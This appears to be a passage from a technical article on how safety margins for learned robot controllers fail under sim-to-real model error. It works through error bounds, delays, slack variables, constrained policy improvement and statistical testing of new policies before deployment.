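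The doubled reward on the real car is encouraging, but it does not directly measure the performance lost to the original margin. The prior policy was both cautious and trained on the wrong physics, while the final policy had learned from the real car. Some of the improvement would probably have appeared even if SOOPER had kept its penalty for uncertainty at the initial level, but Wendl and colleagues do not report that comparison for the car.

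## When do margins fail?

A margin protects a robot only while the model error stays within the bound used to size it, and only if the margin limits the quantity that the error affects. Even a well-sized margin can leave the controller without a feasible plan.

### Errors larger than the bound

The robot that moves towards a wall at 1.00 m has an error bound of 0.02 m per step and a tube of ±0.04 m, so it plans to rest at 0.96 m. If one error is 0.05 m, the deviation becomes half its old value plus 0.05 m, and the robot crosses the limit unless it was already at least 0.02 m short of its plan. If no further error follows, the deviation halves at the next step and the robot is back within the limit. A smaller error of 0.03 m does more harm if it recurs at every step, because the deviation settles at 0.06 m and the robot stays 0.02 m past the limit.

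Sangeerth and colleagues documented a failure with their own simulation-gap function, whose 2024 version assumes a deterministic simulator. In 2026, they took a TurtleBot controller designed with that version and ran it 1,000 times from the same start state in Gazebo, whose physics includes random variation. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. In the original test, the robot had reached its target safely, but a controller that fails in 4.4% of runs passes a single trial 95.6% of the time.

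The team then designed a new controller with the stochastic gap function. It had no collisions in 1,000 runs, which rules out collision rates above 0.3% for that start state at 95% confidence. The theorem covers only the average trajectory, so it doesn't explain this result. The larger bound is a more likely reason. The allowed position error rose from about 0.063 m to 0.112 m per step, although the allowed heading error fell from 0.206 to 0.168 rad.

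The paper's variance estimate gives a rough idea of how much the larger bound helped. The team used a variance of 0.007 for each position coordinate, apparently about ten times what they measured, so the real standard deviation may have been about 2.6 cm per step. If the errors were Gaussian, only one in 40,000 would exceed the new bound, but about 1.7% would exceed the old one, or about seven in a run of 400 steps. Most runs still ended safely, presumably because many of these errors pointed away from the obstacles or the controller corrected them.

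In a second test, a simulated pendulum with the old kind of controller exceeded its limit on angular velocity. With the new controller, the average of 1,000 runs stayed within the limit. The paper omits the individual runs, and many of them could have exceeded the limit even though the average did not.

The remedy is to bound individual errors, or the worst error of each run, with the sampling and conformal rules described earlier. An engineer can also add a safety factor, as Nubert and colleagues did for the KUKA arm. During operation, the controller can compare every new state with its prediction and slow the robot once an error exceeds the bound.

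### Errors measured under a different policy

A measured error bound applies only to the states the robot visited and the commands it received while the engineer recorded data. Suppose the wall robot's error is at most 0.01 m plus a tenth of the commanded move, and the engineer measures the error under a cautious policy that commands at most 0.05 m per step. The largest possible error is 0.015 m, and with K = −0.5 the margin is 0.03 m. A faster policy that commands 0.10 m per step has errors of up to 0.02 m and needs a margin of 0.04 m.

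Optimisation adds to the problem because it favours plans that look better in the model than they are in reality. Suppose a planner compares 100 routes that all have the same real clearance, and its predictions of that clearance have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A margin of 1.64 cm is large enough for 95% of the routes. But the planner picks the route with the largest predicted clearance, and that prediction is too high by 2.5 cm on average. The margin is large enough for the chosen route in only about 0.6% of cases (0.95¹⁰⁰).

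In an extreme case, the margin itself can make a safe robot unsafe. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which a state x must not fall below zero. The nominal model and the real system are

x′ = u and x′ = −(1 + x)u

A positive command therefore raises x in the model but lowers it in reality. The engineer records data for two seconds at a time with the constant command u = −0.3, starting from random values of x between 0 and 1. In reality x rises, so every run is safe. In 90% of runs the model error never exceeds 1.34, and the engineer uses this value as the bound in a barrier condition:

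u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x

For x between 0 and 1, the controller now applies a command between 0.84 and 1.34 to move x away from the limit. In reality, these commands push x below zero in every run. The larger commands also raise the model error to at least 2.5, nearly twice the bound. With a margin of zero, the controller would have applied only zero or negative commands and stayed safe. An engineer would probably notice a model that gets the direction of the command's effect wrong, so real cases should be milder.

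To avoid the problem, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the policy in rounds. In each round they run the current policy, take a high quantile q of the worst error per run, and add an allowance for the change of policy:

new margin = q + κ × |new margin − old margin|

Here κ limits how much the worst error can change per unit change in the margin. Suppose the old margin covers a speed error of 0.10 m/s, the robot's measured quantile is 0.06 m/s and κ is 0.2. The new margin is 0.067 m/s instead of 0.06 m/s. If the quantile were 0.12 m/s, the new margin would be 0.125 m/s. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses the same kind of allowance for a robot among other moving agents, whose behaviour changes when the robot changes its plans.

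The method guarantees safety with a chosen probability after each update, and the margin settles close to a fixed value if κ is below 1/3. However, the theoretical value of κ grows exponentially with the length of a run, so it can be too large to use for long runs. The guarantee also requires at least 600 runs per round for 95% coverage at 95% confidence, about ten times as many as the sampling rule.

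Evidence from a real robot comes from Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*. They trained base policies for a Franka arm with a multi-fingered hand on 890 human demonstrations of eight tasks, such as picking up a credit card and pouring a ball from one cup into another. They then tried to improve these policies in simulation with several methods and tested the results on the real arm, with 8 to 24 trials per task:

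| Training in simulation | Average success in simulation | Average success on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Unconstrained reinforcement learning | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Small corrections to the base policy's actions | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Choice among the base policy's possible actions | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| The same choice plus small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

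Unconstrained training raised success in simulation but more than halved it on hardware. In a task of pushing a ball into a goal, the policy learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that relied on the simulator's contact physics. It succeeded in 91.1% of simulated trials and 20% of real ones.

The most successful method, SCORE, leaves the base policy unchanged. The base policy turns a random input into an action, and SCORE learns which inputs to choose. Apart from small corrections, every action is therefore one that the base policy could have produced, which excludes many of the actions that exploit the simulator. The experiment measured task success and used no margins, so it does not test an error bound directly.

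Restricting the actions in this way does not fully preserve a bound either. Suppose a bound has 95% coverage under the base policy, which chooses a certain action 1% of the time, and the model error for that action always exceeds the bound. If the improved policy always chooses that action, coverage falls to zero. A bound would carry over only if it held for every action the base policy could take, in every state the improved policy reaches.

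### Slips and broken contacts

The braking robot from the first example stops safely on the real floor with its 15 cm margin. But if it reaches an oily stretch where it can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 m to stop from 2 m/s. The speed error in each 0.1 s step then rises from 0.08 to 0.35 m/s, which exceeds the assumed bound of 0.1 m/s and can't be predicted from measurements on dry floor.

Fitting a bound that varies with position does not solve the problem. The gap function of Sangeerth and colleagues includes a correction Lε, where L is a limit on how fast the error changes between samples. At the edge of the oil, the error jumps by 0.27 m/s however close together the samples are. Halving their spacing halves ε but doubles the estimate of L, so the correction does not shrink. If every sample lies on dry floor, the estimate of L stays small and the bound does not account for the error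 on the oil.

Yu and colleagues describe a sudden change in contact on hardware. In their light-bulb task, a policy trained without constraints screwed in the bulb in 99.8% of simulated trials but only three of eight trials on the real arm, while SCORE completed all eight. On the real arm, the unconstrained policy twisted so hard that it pulled the lamp's stand off the table. Once the stand is loose, the hand can move the whole lamp instead of turning the bulb, so model errors measured while the stand was in place no longer apply. The paper reports no forces for this task, so we can't tell whether a stricter force limit would have prevented the stand from coming loose.

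If an engineer knows where the contact might change, the robot can plan for the worse case. To stop within 0.65 m while decelerating at 0.5 m/s², the braking robot has to approach at no more than 0.8 m/s. This limit slows the robot a lot, so it makes sense only near places where oil is likely.

A robot can learn to recover from a failed contact only if the contact does no damage. Yu and colleagues compared two sets of 110 demonstrations for a task in which the hand pinches a small cube. In 40 demonstrations from one set, the operator deliberately missed, dropped or disturbed the cube and then tried again. In the other set, those 40 were ordinary grasps. SCORE reached 100% success on hardware with the first set, but only 40% with the second. In the cube and bottle tasks, the team also displaced the object at random during simulated training to preserve the policy's ability to recover. Without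 these disturbances, success on hardware fell from 100% to 95%.

### Margins on the wrong quantity

Suppose the simulator models the brakes correctly, but the real robot starts to brake 0.1 s after the command. At 2 m/s it travels 0.20 m in that time. With the 15 cm margin, the policy gives the brake command 0.65 m from the wall, which leaves 0.45 m for a stop that needs 0.50 m. The robot hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

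The distance lost to the delay is the speed multiplied by the delay, so a fixed margin in metres fits only one speed:

| Speed | Distance travelled during the delay | Clearance left from a 15 cm margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.05 m | 0.10 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.20 m | none, 0.05 m too little |
| 3.0 m/s | 0.30 m | none, 0.15 m too little |

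A margin that engineers derive from a single test can be too small at higher speeds. Tan and colleagues saw a 97.1 mm incursion with a drone flying at up to 1 m/s. If a slow response caused it, the delay would be about 0.1 s, and a 10 cm margin would be too small at 2 m/s.

A delay also weakens the feedback that keeps a tube narrow. Suppose the wall robot moves at a steady planned speed and its corrections arrive one step late. The deviation then follows

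e⁺ = e + Ke₋ + w

where e₋ is the deviation one step earlier. With K = −0.5, the required margin rises from 4 cm to 6.7 cm. With K = −1, which needed only 2 cm without the delay, no margin is large enough. The late corrections make the robot swing back and forth around its plan, and errors that happen to push in time with the swing increase it without limit. In this case, extra distance from the wall only postpones the collision.

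Engineers can correct for the delay by including it in the nominal model, so that the controller predicts where the robot will be when a command takes effect. The margin then only has to cover the remaining uncertainty. If the model assumes a delay of 0.1 s and the real delay lies between 0.08 and 0.12 s, the position error at 2 m/s is at most 0.04 m. For a learned policy, engineers can vary the delay during training, as Mestres and colleagues did for their drone.

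Comparing how far the robot overshoots when it stops from 1 m/s and from 2 m/s can help identify which quantity needs the margin. An error in the measured position of the wall adds the same distance at both speeds. A delay adds twice as much at the higher speed, and weak brakes add four times as much.

Engineers can misplace a budget margin too, as may have happened with the race car that As and colleagues tested.

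### No feasible plan

Subtracting a margin from the limits can leave no feasible path. Suppose the centre of a robot must stay within 3 cm of the middle of a corridor, but the tube around its planned path extends 4 cm to each side. No path keeps the whole tube inside the limits, so the optimiser has no solution and the controller has no new command to send.

Software often avoids this with slack variables, which let the optimiser exceed a limit in return for a penalty. A tightened limit then becomes

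h·z ≤ b − margin + ε

where ε is the slack. In the corridor, a slack of 1 cm on each side makes the middle line feasible again. If the error bound holds, the real robot can then be at most 1 cm beyond its required limit. But the optimiser chooses the slack anew for each plan, so the engineer can't promise this figure, or any other, in advance.

With a squared penalty, the optimiser can use slack even when a feasible plan exists. Fici and colleagues add ρε² to the cost of a plan, where ε is the slack and ρ = 10,000 in the version with constraint tightening. If relaxing the limit would reduce the cost of the plan by μ = 100 per metre, the optimiser uses a slack of μ/(2ρ), or 5 mm, because a small slack adds almost nothing to a squared penalty. A penalty proportional to ε avoids this if its weight exceeds μ, because the optimiser then uses slack only when no plan is feasible without it.

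Fici and colleagues needed slack because many of their simulated runs started outside the speed and tilt limits. They kept the motor's voltage limit strict but also relaxed the terminal set, which removes the usual proof that a plan within the limits will exist at the next step. They do not report how much slack the controllers used.

A learned policy can also face an infeasible constraint. Tangri and Calliess first tested SPiDR with the recommended weight for its disagreement penalty, which was 120 in a small grid task. No policy they found could meet the budget with this weight. In that situation, their training algorithm updates the policy only to reduce the cost, not to increase the reward. They eventually used a weight of 5.

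Before deployment, an engineer can check whether the tightened limits leave any room, at least for fixed obstacles. If there is no room, a better model or slower motion can shrink the tube. During operation, a controller that finds no new plan can keep following the previous one, which still ends in a safe resting state if the error bound holds and the obstacles have not moved. If the software has to use slack, the engineer can cap it at the size of the margin, so that at least the planned path stays within the real limit. The engineer can also have the robot stop or raise an alarm whenever the slack is not zero.

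### Testing a new policy before it runs

The most direct way to detect a failing margin is to run the policy and count violations. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this with the final controller, starting from the states it will face in use. For N independent runs with k failures, it describes the probability of a safe run by a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. With 100 runs, the test supports a safety rate of 97% at 95% confidence if no run fails, and 95.3% if one does. The test needs no error bound and covers whole runs, so it avoids the change of distribution described above. But on hardware, the test detects an unsafe policy only after the policy has caused damage.

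Tangri and Calliess avoid this risk with Dejavu, a November 2026 method that tests a new policy on data from an older, safe one. This works because both policies choose their actions partly at random, so the older policy sometimes does what the new one would do more often.

Suppose the older policy turns left 80% of the time, at a cost of 0, and right 20% of the time, at a cost of 1. The new policy would turn each way half the time. Dejavu multiplies the cost of each recorded right turn by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The average weighted cost is then 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, which is the new policy's expected cost. The calculation uses turns recorded on the real robot and does not use the simulator.

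In a longer run, the combined weight is the product of the ratios at all the steps, so a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a weight of about 21,000. A few runs would then dominate the average. Dejavu therefore keeps the new policy close to the old one during training and caps the combined weight, at about 2.7 in the experiments.

To decide whether the new policy is safe enough, Dejavu treats the data as a series of bets. It starts with a capital of 1 and after each run multiplies the capital by

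1 + s(m − Y)

Y is the weighted cost of the run, scaled between 0 and 1, m is the cost limit on the same scale, and s is a stake that Dejavu sets before it looks at the run. Low costs increase the capital. If the new policy's real cost were above the limit, the capital would tend to fall, and the probability that it ever reached 1/α would be at most α. Dejavu therefore approves the policy as soon as the capital reaches 1/α. It can check after every batch of runs without weakening the guarantee.

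Once approved, the new policy replaces the old one, collects data and becomes the reference for the next candidate. Each test uses part of a fixed total error probability. In the experiments, this total was 7.5%, and a separate 2.5% covered the possibility that the first policy was unsafe. The probability that Dejavu ever deploys an unsafe policy is therefore at most 10%, however many tests it runs.

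The guarantee depends on four main assumptions:

- The cost of a single step has a known maximum.
- The combined weight never exceeds the cap.
- Nobody uses the old policy's current test data to train or choose the new policy.
- The first policy is safe, or has passed a similar test on its own data.

The runs must also be independent, and the real robot's physics must not change.

A poor simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it can produce policies whose real cost is close to or above the limit. A policy above the limit should fail the test, and one just below it takes many runs to approve. When random variation between runs dominates, halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. A stricter budget in simulation increases that distance, so a margin can reduce the number of runs even though the guarantee holds without one.

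Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks. In each, one simulator trained the policies and another with less favourable physics stood in for the real world, so no hardware was involved:

| Benchmark | What incurs a cost | Cost limit | Difference in the stand-in for reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity, a two-legged runner | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Stronger actuators, less mass and damping |
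| PointGoal, a robot that drives to a goal | Entering one of 16 hazard regions | 8 | Stronger actuators, different mass, less damping, commands one step late |
| IcyLake, a 4 × 4 grid | Stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |

Dejavu met its safety target on all three benchmarks, over 20 training runs on each, and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR. High-confidence policy improvement, an older test based on the same idea, was safe but hardly improved its policy. Constrained policy optimization, which learns directly in the stand-in for reality, earned the most reward but often deployed policies above the cost limit. Twenty runs are too few to confirm the 10% target, because even with no failures they would rule out only failure rates above 14%.

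The second assumption did not fully hold. The share of the total weight remaining after capping should be 100%, but it averaged 80% for the runner, 92% for PointGoal and 98% for IcyLake. Capping can only lower the estimated cost, so it makes a policy look safer than it is. If the runner lost 20% of the weight evenly over a run, the paper's formula would allow the test to underestimate the cost by up to 20, four times the limit. The actual error was probably much smaller, since the deployed policies met the safety target when the team measured their costs separately. But for the runner, the evidence of safety comes more from those measurements than from the theorem.

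Dejavu also needs a lot of data. With the settings for the runner, even a policy that never incurs a cost needs about 430 runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test. Over all its tests, Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million steps for the runner, 8.65 million for PointGoal and 0.8 million for IcyLake. A robot that receives 50 commands a second would need about two days of continuous operation to collect the data for either the runner or PointGoal.

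Data collected over a long time may no longer describe the robot. If its tyres wear down or it moves to a different floor, the assumption of fixed physics fails, and the engineer has to test the policy again with new data.
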